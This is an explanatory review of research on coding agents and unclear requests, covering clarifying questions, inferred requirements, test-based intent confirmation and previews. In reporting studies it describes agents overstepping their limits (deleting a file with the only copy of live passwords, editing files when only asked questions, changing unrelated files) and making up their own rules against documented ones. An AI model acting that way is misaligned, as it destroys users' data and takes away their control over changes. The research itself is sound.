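The trained model solved only three more tasks than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it needed 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues describe its score as 88% of what the agent achieved with the full report, but the agent reached 54% of the full-report score without asking any questions. The trained model recovered 75% of the performance lost to missing information, and GPT-5 recovered 69%.

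The reason the training worked is less clear. When the researchers left out the reward for answerability, the agent solved only 24.4% of tasks, and they concluded that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the agent's information. But the share of answerable questions had fallen only from 37.3% to 34.1%. An earlier version of the model, not yet trained with any of these rewards, asked a slightly higher share of answerable questions than the final version but solved just 24.2% of tasks. The share of answerable questions therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

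*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* takes a more direct approach, rewarding questions that reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal.

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, gave the decision to ask to a second agent, which watches the first edit code and judges whether information is missing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles, the pair solved 69.40% of a set of unclear bug reports, while a single agent that could also ask solved 61.20%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a practitioner's guide, Claude solved 54.80% in the same study when it couldn't ask and 70.40% when it had full information. The pair therefore recovered 94% of the loss from missing information, and the single agent recovered 41%.

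The pair also seemed to skip questions when it didn't need them. It asked nothing on 31.2% of tasks and solved 76.92% of those tasks. An agent that couldn't ask solved 77.56% of the same tasks, so questions were probably unnecessary there. With a different model, Kimi K2.6, the pair reached the same overall success rate but asked on 87% of tasks, with almost nine questions each.

This method worked less well in tests by Fang and colleagues, who compared it with CONTRA. It often failed to ask necessary questions. The tests used short puzzles, which give an agent no large body of code to explore and fewer chances to discover that something is missing.

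### What developers tell models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published instructions on unclear requests. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. If the intent is unclear, the model should usually give an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate. An agent should be more careful and limit the irreversible harm a misunderstanding might cause.

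The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, warns against reading requests too literally or too liberally. Giving only one word to someone who asks for a word that means "happy" would be too literal, because they may want several to choose from. Rewriting an essay's argument when someone asks for better flow would probably be too liberal. Under the constitution, Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. During long tasks, it should look for ways to avoid making people wait, such as making its choices clear and reversible and carrying on with other work. The best time to stop for confirmation is just before a potentially destructive action.

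Both documents fit the rule that an agent should ask when the expected harm from a mistake is greater than the burden of answering a question. A model asked to remove duplicates from a list could return `[1,2,3,4]` and add that it kept one copy of each number. A user who wanted every copy of a repeated number removed, leaving `[1,3,4]`, could then correct it in a few words.

Stating assumptions helps only if the model identifies the ones it has made and the user reads them. For example, the coding agent that CONTRA's plugin reviewed left many of its choices out of its account of its work, and users can't correct assumptions that appear only in the code.

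### Questions in real sessions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code measured how often the agent stops to ask for clarification. The data on stops cover 500,000 interactive sessions, according to captions reproduced by MarketNews. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, a professional body for investors. Both became more common as tasks grew harder, but Claude's stops increased faster.

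Darwin AI's *How Much Freedom Do We Give AI Agents?* lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped and why people interrupted it. Claude stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), to gather diagnostic information (21%) or to clarify a vague request (13%). People interrupted to supply missing technical context (32%), because Claude seemed stuck or slow (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%).

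Claude Code asked questions quite often, but the study doesn't show whether it asked when it needed to. In a benchmark, researchers can count the questions a model should have asked because they know what information they removed, but nobody has a list of everything a user left out in a real session. The comparison with interruptions also depends on how closely people watch, since they can't interrupt while they're away.

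Users who interrupted to supply technical context had information that Claude lacked. Some of them may have been correcting a guess that Claude would have avoided by asking. Experienced users interrupted more often than new ones, even though they more often let Claude run without approving each action, possibly because they were better at spotting when it needed help.

### The case against asking more

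According to *LHAW*, a question breaks the user's concentration and stops the work until the user replies, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. People often delegate a task because they don't want to think about its details. An agent that stops at midnight to ask about a minor doubt may still be waiting for an answer in the morning. People face the same tension with each other, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) models their clarification questions as a balance between caution and the pressure to act.

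Agents can also fill in many missing details themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the unclear software repair tasks in *LHAW* without a user to ask, and having one available didn't raise its score. It presumably found many of the details in the existing code.

But even good guessing can miss things on these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 69% without a user and 91% when it could ask, well above Claude's 79%. Claude chose to ask in only 11% of its attempts, so its score reflects the help it got from those few questions and doesn't measure how much a user could have told it.

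Which questions an agent asks matters more than how many it asks. *LHAW* tested this by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about its user in 300 attempts at tool-use tasks. When told that the user was sitting with it and waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions, and its average score for partial progress was 25.6 points higher than when it had nobody to ask. When told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, it asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions asked of the waiting user added 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 asked of the executive.

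Someone who delegates to avoid questions can give an agent a similar instruction, and it will probably ask less. They can expect somewhat worse results, since the busy executive's agent missed about a third of the improvement that questions could bring. Whether the trade-off is acceptable depends on what the agent might get wrong. An instruction to save questions for serious matters works only if the agent can tell which matters are serious to that user.

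## Requirements the user does not know about

The benchmarks in the last section use a simulated user who has the missing information and supplies it when the model asks. Real users may not know how their own system behaves, or may be wrong about it, in which case they can't answer the model's question or they answer it incorrectly.

### A retry that charges customers twice

In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a shop whose online checkout keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", assuming that a payment that times out has failed. The request logs show that most of these payments went through and that only the reply got lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge those customers twice.

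Confirming the request wouldn't reliably prevent the module from charging a customer twice. If the agent asks whether to charge the card again after a timeout, or reads back "When a payment times out, I'll charge the card again", the owner will say yes. A better question would be whether a payment can go through even though it timed out, but the owner either doesn't know or wrongly thinks it can't. The answer is in the logs, so an agent that reads them can make the module check whether the first payment succeeded before trying again.

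Liu and colleagues distinguish three sets of requirements:

- **True requirements** are what the project needs the finished work to do. Here, the order must go through and the customer must pay exactly once.
- **Stated requirements** are what the user asks for, based on a partial and possibly mistaken understanding. Here, the module must pay again after a timeout.
- **Inferred requirements** are the agent's current estimate of the true ones, based on the instruction and the project together.

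They argue that an agent should treat the instruction as evidence of the true requirements, not as the objective. They use the term *outcome alignment* for meeting the true requirements while the stated ones are still incomplete. In this example, outcome alignment doesn't conflict with the owner's intent. The owner doesn't want customers to pay twice and would say so if asked, but doesn't know that the instruction would have this effect.

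Liu and colleagues read 100 real coding sessions, in which users wrote an average of 17 messages. In 56% of the sessions, the first instruction left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later in those sessions, 52% could have been inferred from the project.

That second figure probably overstates what an agent could have known at the start. It includes requirements that emerged only from errors and results during the session, and the people who judged these requirements already knew what the user later asked for. Some users may also have planned to give their instructions in stages. For the other 48%, the agent would still have needed to hear from the user.

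### Testing whether agents find the missing requirements

Liu and colleagues then built *TiGanEval*, a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of them in 39% of the tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%, but an agent can discover the rest from the project's code, its records or experiments. A task runs as follows:

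1. A simulated user, who knows only part of what the project needs, gives the instruction.
2. The agent investigates, edits the project and submits its work. It can ask questions, but the user says "I do not know" when the answer lies outside what they know.
3. Software checks the work against all five requirements without showing the agent or the user the results.
4. If the work fails, the user sees one consequence, such as a customer who has paid twice, and writes a new instruction.
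5. The agent can submit up to four times.

Each model also did the tasks with a full specification, and again with the partial instruction and an order to follow it literally. The table shows the share of tasks in which four of the models met all five requirements:

| Model | Literal, first submission | Partial, first submission | Partial, after four | Full specification, first submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
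| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.1% | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 10.9% | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 9.4% | 10.9% | 31.3% | 78.1% |

The eight frontier models in the study, none from Anthropic or Google, had first-submission success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower when they had only the partial instruction. This measure is strict because one missed requirement fails the whole task, but the share of individual requirements met also fell, by 23 to 43 points.

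Telling the models to treat the instruction as evidence, rather than execute it literally, raised the share of requirements met on the first submission by 16 to 34 percentage points. But the literal prompt forbade them to infer anything from the project's records, so the comparison doesn't show how much they infer by default.

### Why complaints and plans did not help more

A complaint describes what went wrong without stating the rule that would prevent it. The eight models met 45% of the reported requirements at the next submission and another 15% at the one after. They did not meet the remaining 40% at either submission, although the same models met most of those when they had the full specification.

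In one task, the user wants a nightly check for unexpected changes to the settings of several services. A problem that lasts several nights should stay a single entry in the records, but the instruction doesn't mention this. When the user complained about duplicate entries, GPT-5.6 Luna went back to the records of past runs and adopted the project's own rules for identifying an entry. This also met a requirement nobody had mentioned, about when an entry closes and a new one opens. Luna met all five requirements by its fourth submission. GPT-5.6 Sol fixed only the symptom described in the first complaint, received another complaint about the same requirement, and twice resubmitted its work unchanged. It met two of the five requirements by the end.

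Liu and colleagues also tested three models in a plan mode, in which the agent investigated without changing anything, wrote a plan, and then carried it out. The share of tasks solved on the first submission stayed at 3.1% for Luna, but fell from 21.9% to 17.2% for Kimi K3 and from 25.0% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These drops amount to only three tasks for Kimi and two for DeepSeek, but the share of requirements each model met fell by more than 11 points. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out an incomplete plan. No user reviewed these plans, but a review might not have caught the problems, since an owner who thinks that timed-out payments have failed would probably approve a plan to retry them.

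The evidence was often in front of the agent. Liu and colleagues audited 100 failed attempts by all twelve models they had tested, including four small ones, and found that 72 involved mishandled evidence:

| What the agent did | Failures |
|---|---|
| Made up a rule and kept to it despite the project's documented one | 25 |
| Ran a test that showed the problem but didn't fix it | 21 |
| Fixed the reported case but not the rule behind it | 11 |
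| Followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| Never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |

In most of the remaining failures, the agent broke down altogether, for example by repeating the same action.

### Intent that forms during the work

An agent can find the fact that the shop's owner lacks by reading the shop's logs, but it can't look up what tone a user wants for an essay if the user hasn't decided. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson, finds the draft wrong without knowing why, and suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what type of unique tone, and the user doesn't know. The user then finds an emotional draft too much and a toned-down one too distant. After several more turns, the user realises that they want an essay that is personally revealing but emotionally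 restrained.

Kim and colleagues model the user's intent as a set of wishes that grows during the conversation:

*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*_T

Users can express only the wishes they already know they have. A reply can help them discover a more specific one by asking about it directly or by showing something that satisfies it. If a user wants a poem about a pet but hasn't thought of a cat, asking "What type of pet?" doesn't help, but a draft about a cat may. Kim and colleagues trained small models by rewarding them for each wish a simulated user discovered and penalizing long replies. In creative writing, the best version of Qwen3-8B scored 45.2% for discovery, while the original model scored 39.0% when prompted to help users discover their intent.

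The simulated user was built on the theory that open questions fail, so these scores can't confirm the theory. A study with 75 people gives a little independent support. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. About 25 people used each model, so the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

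Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, measured how well models identify a task that the user can describe only vaguely at first. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of decisions made when part of the situation is hidden. The state at turn *t* is

*s*_t = (*x*\*, *i*_t, *h*_t)

where *x*\* is the task the user really needs done, *i*_t is the user's current understanding of it, and *h*_t is the conversation so far. The assistant sees only *h*_t. At each turn, it must decide whether to continue the conversation or start the task.

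In one example, a simulated user says "I need something to keep him busy", and the right product is a toy excavator. After such vague openings, 14 models on average picked the right task from 15 candidates in 22% of shopping cases, 28% of office tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 typically settled on a task within about two turns. The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better in normal use.

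Dai and colleagues also had 50 people play the assistant, for five products and with more concrete opening requests. The participants chose correctly 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the best model and about 25% for the median model. When the models read the conversations that people had conducted, their median rose to 49.5%, so they could evidently choose about as well as people once someone else had asked the questions.

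An agent that has identified the intent must still do the work correctly. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), which tests agents with different kinds of simulated user, found that recovering more of the intent doesn't always lead to better task completion. Intent can also change during the conversation, and *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models it as a hidden state that changes from turn to turn.

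Kim and colleagues warn that when a user has no direction, the assistant has more influence over what the user comes to want. *SPEAR* (2026) argues more broadly that alignment also concerns how working with AI reshapes people's judgment. For example, someone who picks the best of three drafts may be choosing among options that reflect the model's preferences.

### When an agent infers too much

*TiGanEval* does little to discourage excessive inference. It aims to include only requirements that any reasonable owner of the project would have, and an agent can make other changes without penalty unless they break one of the five requirements. In real projects, owners disagree about what is necessary. The audit also suggests that inference is risky, since agents made up their own rule in 25 of the failures but followed the user's mistaken belief in only 10.

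Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Overeager Coding Agents* how such guesses can do damage. They asked four coding agents to tidy a folder containing two project files, two pieces of rubbish and `.env.old`, which held the only copy of a live system's passwords. Three of the four deleted `.env.old`. Nobody had asked them to delete backups, though an agent might reasonably infer from the name that the file was out of date.

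In paired tests of Claude Code, Qu and colleagues found that it exceeded its authority in 0% of cases when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when they removed that passage. Users can therefore prevent some of this damage by stating limits, but only where they foresee the danger.

Some agents treat a question as an instruction. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who asked only "how" and "why" questions. GPT-5.6 Terra changed files in 6 of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and Kimi K3 in 31. These counts include harmless edits to comments and notes, and a human check suggested that only about half of the flagged cases went beyond such edits. Kimi K3 also improved the most in *TiGanEval* when prompted to infer requirements, so the same readiness to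 go beyond the user's wording may help with one task and do harm in another. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of cases on file-management tasks.

Developers want models to infer what users leave unstated, but with restraint. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about people's deeper intentions rather than practise "naive instruction-following", but also to treat people as capable of deciding what is good for them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in unstated details while carefully controlling side effects.

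### Acting on an inference or reporting it first

An agent can reasonably act on an inference if the project's evidence supports it, the change falls within the requested work, and the user can easily undo it. Making the retry module check for an earlier payment meets these conditions if the code isn't live yet. The agent should still tell the owner what it found, because the owner may be acting on the same false belief elsewhere, for example by telling customers to pay again.

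The agent should report to the user before acting if its inference leads to something the user didn't ask for or can't undo. Suppose the logs also show that some customers have already paid twice. The agent should tell the owner before refunding them, even if a refund seems obviously right, because the owner asked for a retry module and somebody may have sent the refunds already. It should likewise leave `.env.old` alone and ask about it.

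Some choices remain even when the agent knows all the facts. If the payment provider can't say whether the first payment succeeded, the shop must either risk losing the sale or risk charging the customer twice. The agent can learn from the logs how often each would happen, but the owner has to decide which is worse.

If the evidence contradicts an explicit instruction, the agent should point out the conflict and ask the user before acting. For example, if the owner has said to retry every timed-out payment immediately, the agent could reply, "Most payments that timed out went through, so retrying would charge those customers twice. Should I check first?" The owner didn't know whether timed-out payments go through, but can easily answer this question.

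## Confirming intent with examples and tests

Users can often confirm what they want by looking at one input and the output a program would give for it. For example, a shop owner who can't read code can still say whether a customer should pay twice.

### Why an example is easier to judge than code

A user judging `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` has to know Python, work out what the line does to any list, and compare that with what they want. If they are instead shown that `[1,2,3,2,4]` becomes `[1,2,3,4]`, they only need to make the comparison, and for only one list, so a user who wanted `[1,3,4]` would say no at once.

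People who have learned some programming can still have this difficulty. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) asked 32 beginners to predict the output of short programs that a language model had written, and concluded that they struggled to understand the code.

### How TiCoder chooses an example

Users find it hard to think up enough examples to rule out every wrong program. Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, had the model write them instead. Their system, TiCoder, works like this:

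1. The user describes a function in ordinary language.
2. The model writes many candidate programs and many tests. Each test pairs an input with an expected output, which may be wrong.
3. The system runs every test on every program.
4. It shows the user the test that splits the programs most evenly between passing and failing, and asks whether the expected output is right.
5. The user answers yes, no or undefined.
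6. After a yes, the system discards the programs that fail the test. After a no, it discards the programs that pass. After "undefined", it discards nothing.
7. It repeats steps 4 to 6 until it runs out of tests or reaches a limit. The user then receives the remaining programs in ranked order, along with the approved tests.

"Undefined" is for tests that have no right answer. For example, a test might pass −4 to a square root function that handles only positive numbers, or assert that a function returning the current day of the week returns Sunday.

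Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, give the score that TiCoder uses to choose a test:

*s*(*t*) = min(passing, failing) ÷ max(passing, failing)

Here "passing" and "failing" are the numbers of remaining programs that pass and fail test *t*. The score is 1 for an even split and 0 if every program gives the same result. With an even split, either answer removes half the programs.

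In the paper's example, a user wants a function that returns true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The user means exactly two sequences, as in `aa_bb`, but doesn't specify the number. The model writes three programs and three tests. In the table, `Aa_bb` stands for any string of this kind that starts with a capital letter.

| Test | Program 1 (allows capitals and extra sequences) | Program 2 (allows extra sequences) | Program 3 (correct) | Score |
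|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Aa_bb` gives true | Pass | Fail | Fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb_cc` gives true | Pass | Pass | Fail | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb` gives true | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 |

Before the user answers, TiCoder ranks the programs by how many tests they pass, which puts the correct program last. The first two tests tie for the highest score because the score doesn't factor in which answer is more likely. If the user sees `aa_bb_cc` first and says no, TiCoder removes Programs 1 and 2, leaving only the correct one. If the user sees `Aa_bb` first and says no, TiCoder removes only Program 1 and needs a second question to remove Program 2.

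Both papers end the example by printing the program the user would receive. It checks strings against the pattern `^[a-z]_[a-z]+$`, which lacks a plus sign after the first `[a-z]` and so allows only one letter before the underscore. The program would reject `aa_bb`, which the user has just approved. This is probably a misprint, but it is easy to miss when reading the code, and running the test would reveal it immediately.

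The system can also waste a question because the score ignores programs that crash. In one benchmark task, which involves the zeros in a list of numbers, 8 programs passed a test with an empty list, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The test scored 8/11, or 0.73, the highest for that task. But the benchmark's own solution also crashes on an empty list, so the right answer was "undefined" and the system discarded nothing.

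### A study with 15 programmers

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method with 15 people, six from industry and nine from universities, though Lahiri later described all of them as professional developers. The three tasks were the underscore function, a function to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, and a function to find the largest product of a rising run of neighbouring numbers. For each task, participants had to pick the correct program from a set of suggestions or say that none was correct. The full set had four faulty programs written by GPT-3.5 and one correct solution from a benchmark.

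Each participant used a different assistant for each task. One listed the five programs. The second first asked participants to judge two tests, and the third gave them the two inputs and asked for the outputs. Both then removed the programs that were inconsistent with the answers.

| | No tests | Judging tests | Supplying outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental load (0 to 100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
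| Average time per task | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |

Only the 84% result differed significantly from the 40% without tests. Participants reported significantly lower mental load with either kind of test. The differences in time weren't significant, so answering the questions didn't slow people down noticeably.

Some of the improvement probably came from having less to read. Participants who answered the tests correctly had only three or four programs left to compare, and they could reuse the tests when they ran the code.

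The participants were also confirming the researchers' intent rather than their own. The researchers described each task to them and answered questions about it, and the description of the underscore function already specified two sequences. The study therefore shows that tests help people recognise a program that does what they already know they want, but not how often a test reveals a choice they hadn't considered.

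Even without TiCoder, people used examples. One participant who wasn't sure what "increasing contiguous subsequence" meant asked whether the answer for the numbers 1, 2, 4, 1 would be 1 by 2 by 4.

### The gain with a perfect user

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on hundreds of tasks, using each benchmark's reference solution in place of a user. They reported that when this simulated user could correct wrong outputs, pass@1 rose by an average of about 46 percentage points within five interactions. But the gains in their results for individual models average about 33.5 points. The weakest models raise that average, since the two versions of GPT-4 gained 16 to 22 points.

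Most of the benefit came from the first question. On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, yes-or-no answers raised GPT-4-32k's pass@1 from 67.1% to 81.6% after one question and to 83.7% after five. TiCoder can only choose among programs the model has already written, and in 12.7% of these tasks none of GPT-4-32k's 100 programs was correct.

Running a test on the finished programs also worked better than showing it to the model beforehand, which doesn't guarantee that the model's program will pass it. GPT-4-32k scored 78.3% when the request included one of the benchmark's own tests and 80.9% when it included all of them.

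Like other simulated users, the reference solution is unrealistically good at answering questions. For example, it can compute the 100th prime number. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on what TiCoder could achieve with real people.

Simulating a perfect user also makes hard questions look better than they are. In the simulations, supplying the correct output always worked better than answering yes or no, because it gives the system more information. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) found a similar pattern when it chose questions by expected information gain, the average amount an answer should narrow the possibilities. After four questions, GPT-4o-mini solved 87.2% of programming tasks with open questions and 75.3% with yes-or-no questions. The order was reversed among Fakhoury and colleagues' participants, with 64% correct when they supplied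 outputs and 84% when they judged tests, although that difference wasn't significant.

### Wrong answers remove the right program

In the task about the smallest missing number, counting starts from 0, so the answer for `[1,2,4,6]` is 0. Everyone who saw the test with that output agreed with it. When participants had to supply the output themselves, half answered 3, the first number missing from inside the list.

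An answer of 3 makes TiCoder discard every program that returns 0, including the correct one. The user can't recover by reading the remaining programs, because none of them is right. If the user keeps the mistaken example as a test, any later corrected version of the program will also fail it.

Judging an output may not be much safer when the suggested output is wrong. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that participants who correctly accepted 0 might also have accepted 3 if the test had shown that instead. But people do catch some wrong outputs. One test for the underscore function gave true as the expected output for `Hello_world`, and everyone who judged it rejected it.

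The risk of eliminating the correct program grows with each question. If a user answers 90% of questions correctly and the errors are independent, the correct program remains after five questions only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Letting people skip a question helps when they know they are unsure, but the participants who answered 3 may well have felt certain.

To better tolerate users' mistakes, a system could lower a program's rank rather than discard it. If users are right 80% of the time, a yes-or-no answer should multiply the odds of a program that matches it, relative to one that doesn't, by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Later answers could then outweigh a mistake.

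### Choosing between behaviours

In *Choose, Don't Label*, Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026) made the questions easier by letting users choose between behaviours. In their example, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. She edits one photo to show what she means, but the edit also fits a program that blurs everyone who isn't smiling, and another that blurs everyone who isn't blonde. To tell these programs apart, an older system might ask her to label every face in a crowded photo.

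Their system, Socrates, instead describes an imaginary photo. Alice is blonde and smiling, X is smiling but not blonde, and Y is blonde but not smiling. It then asks who should stay unblurred:

- only Alice
- Alice and X
- Alice and Y
- none of these

To build a question, Socrates looks for a situation in which many candidate programs behave differently, groups the programs by what they do there, and merges the groups into at most four options. Any answer removes at least this share of the programs:

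1 − (largest group ÷ all programs)

If 100 programs fall into groups of 40, 30, 20 and 10, every answer removes at least 60, whereas a yes-or-no question can't guarantee removing more than 50.

In a study with 18 computer science students, participants answered 88.5% of multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 64.1% of questions that asked them to write the output themselves. The gap was small for tables (93.8% against 86.7%) and large for image searches (92.3% against 57.8%). If errors are independent, the correct program would still be a candidate after two multiple-choice questions 78% of the time, but after two requests for an output only 41% of the time.

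Socrates works with specialised languages for editing images and rearranging data, where software can analyse exactly how two programs differ. Ordinary Python is much harder to analyse this way. Socrates also uses a language model to translate each question from logic into English, and nothing checks the translation.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) uses a comparison like CONTRA's and saves the user's decision. Suppose a user asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere from its radius, but doesn't say what should happen if the radius is negative. The model writes one program that reports an error and another that uses the number as given. The system finds that they differ for a radius of −2, where the first reports an error and the second returns −33.51. The user picks one result, and the system saves the choice, the input and the chosen result as a "decision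 pin".

Ordinary tests often fail to check a choice that the request left open. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for requests that each left one known choice open, and 42.7% of the sets had no test that could distinguish the two readings. The pin method found an input that isolated the intended choice in 34 of 40 tasks with one model and 36 with another. Mitsui didn't measure how well people make these choices or how long they take.

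A saved pin can also show that a later instruction has overridden an earlier decision. One pin recorded that a function should accept decimals and return 29.75 for an input of 3.5. When the models were given a longer list of rules, including one requiring an error for invalid input, they began to reject decimals as invalid. When asked to compare the rules, neither model found the conflict in any of five attempts, but running the pinned example exposed it immediately.

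### What examples leave open

An approved test specifies what should happen only for the input it names. A user who confirms that `[1,2,3,2,4]` should become `[1,3,4]` has shown that they want every copy of a repeated number removed, but not whether they want the result sorted in ascending order.

Barnaby and colleagues found that this kind of gap caused most failures in the older systems they tested. Those systems stopped asking questions once all the remaining programs agreed on a fixed collection of inputs, then picked one at random. The programs could still differ on other inputs, so even with a simulated user who never made mistakes, the systems found a fully correct program in only 76% to 86% of tasks, depending on the system. Socrates solved all 157 tasks under the same conditions, though its candidates always included the correct program.

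TiCoder's choice of examples and ClarifyGPT's questions both depend on differences in how the programs behave, and often there are none. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, collected ten programs for each of several hundred deliberately unclear requests. Depending on the model and how the requests were unclear, all ten programs behaved identically in 50% to 73% of cases. The researchers then let GPT-4.1-mini ask a simulated user about any differences between its programs. On the ambiguous requests, its success rate rose from 36.4% to 51.3%. By the end, its programs for every task behaved identically, but in 48.7% of tasks they were wrong.

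TiCoder partly guards against this because it can show a test that every program passes. If all the programs keep one copy of each number, the test "`[1,2,3,2,4]` gives `[1,2,3,4]`" scores 0. A user who wanted `[1,3,4]` would still reject it, and TiCoder would discard every program. That leaves the user with nothing to run, but it reveals a misreading that comparing the programs would miss. Since TiCoder shows such tests last, it may be worth showing the user one ordinary example in every session, whatever its score.

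Some programs produce outputs that a person can't judge. Yuan and colleagues, whose review system outperformed TiCoder in their tests, point out that results in data science are often statistical and depend on the data. If a program estimates that a price change will raise sales by 3.2%, the user can't tell whether that is right because they don't already know the answer. They could judge a simpler case, such as made-up data in which the price has no effect, but that would reveal little about how the program should handle missing records or unusual weeks.

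Examples are harder to write for software that stores information, because the result of a request depends on what happened before. The correct outcome of "Refund order 17" depends on whether the customer has paid, whether the goods have shipped and whether somebody has already issued a refund. A useful example has to include that history and show every change that matters, not just the message "Refund complete".

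### Previews and dry runs

The same approach works for an agent's actions if the example shows the situation before and after. A preview lets the user see the effect before it happens. There are several ways to produce one:

| Method | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run | `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete | The tool must offer this mode |
| Trial on a copy | An agent reorganises a copy of a folder and shows the differences | The copy may lack live data or connections |
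| Held changes | An agent changes a database but doesn't save until the user has seen the result | Some effects, such as sending an email, can't wait inside the database |
| Prediction | A model describes the page that should follow a click | The prediction may be wrong |

A dry run would have been useful when Qu and colleagues asked agents to tidy a folder. If the agents had first listed the files they planned to delete, including `.env.old`, the user could have objected, provided they remembered that this file held the only copy of the passwords.

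Predicting an action's result is useful when no tool can do a dry run. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a web agent that simulates the page a click on "Purchase" would open and changes its plan if the simulated page shows an unintended charge. A prediction is weaker evidence than a dry run, because a model that has misunderstood the website may also predict the wrong page.

A preview should show the result of an action, since a description of the action can be accurate and still mislead. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested different ways for agents to specify file edits. Edits that specified a line number corrupted 99.1% of files without raising an error when the file had shifted by one line. A user asked to approve "replace line 40" would have no warning of this, but could notice that the wrong line had changed if shown the file before and after. Althoubi also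 tested an automatic check that caught 95.8% of invalid shell commands before they ran and wrongly flagged 10.0% of valid ones, but such a check doesn't establish whether a valid command is the one the user wanted.

An action may have effects that the preview leaves out. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved database update that also leaves an unapproved notification. The paper's system, EffectMatch, collects the lasting changes an agent makes within a controlled area and makes them final only after comparing them with what the application approved. On 206 business tasks, it blocked every incorrect change tested and let all the correct runs through. *Cordon* (2026) similarly groups the pending effects of a whole task so that they can be checked together before any become irreversible.

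The situation can also change between the preview and the action. Suppose an agent shows a list of 200 inactive customers and the user agrees to delete them. If the agent then searches again and deletes whatever it finds, it may remove someone who wasn't on the list. It should delete only the customers the user saw, after checking that none of them has since become active.

A list of 200 names is also too long for most people to check carefully, and TiCoder's way of choosing tests suggests which names to show first. "Inactive" might mean that a customer hasn't logged in for a year or hasn't bought anything for a year. Most of the 200 may be inactive in both senses, so asking about them wouldn't show which sense the user meant. The agent should put a customer who logged in yesterday but last bought something two years ago at the top of the list, and ask whether to delete that one.

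## Showing the user a plan or a description of the program

A list of 200 names shows which customers an agent would delete today, but not the rule it used to choose them. If the agent is going to repeat the job every month, the user needs to know the rule. Suppose the request was "Delete inactive customers each month". An agent could show the user three kinds of text:

| Text | What the model works from | Example |
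|---|---|---|
| Restatement | The request | "Each month I'll delete customers who haven't logged in for a year." |
| Plan | The request and whatever the agent has looked up | "1. Read each customer's last login from the accounts table. 2. Delete customers whose last login was over a year ago. 3. Email you the total." |
| Description | The finished program | "For each customer, if the last login is empty or more than 365 days ago, delete the customer." |

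A user who meant "hasn't bought anything for a year" could object to the restatement. The plan gives the user more to check, such as its use of the accounts table, which they may know leaves out logins from the phone app. Only the description shows that the program will delete customers with no recorded login, who may include everyone who signed up this morning. The model made that choice, or that mistake, while writing the code, so the restatement and the plan, which were written earlier, could not have revealed it.

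The agent can show the user a plan before writing the program, or a description after writing it but before running it. If the user objects to the description, only the work of writing the code is wasted.

### How agents present plans

Several coding agents have a plan mode, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. As Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) explain in *WAYPOINT*, it works roughly like this:

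1. The developer asks for a change.
2. The agent reads the relevant files and traces how data moves through the program, without editing anything.
3. It writes a plan that lists the files it will change and how.
4. The developer accepts the plan or asks for revisions in the chat. Some tools also let the developer edit it directly.
5. The agent carries out the accepted plan.

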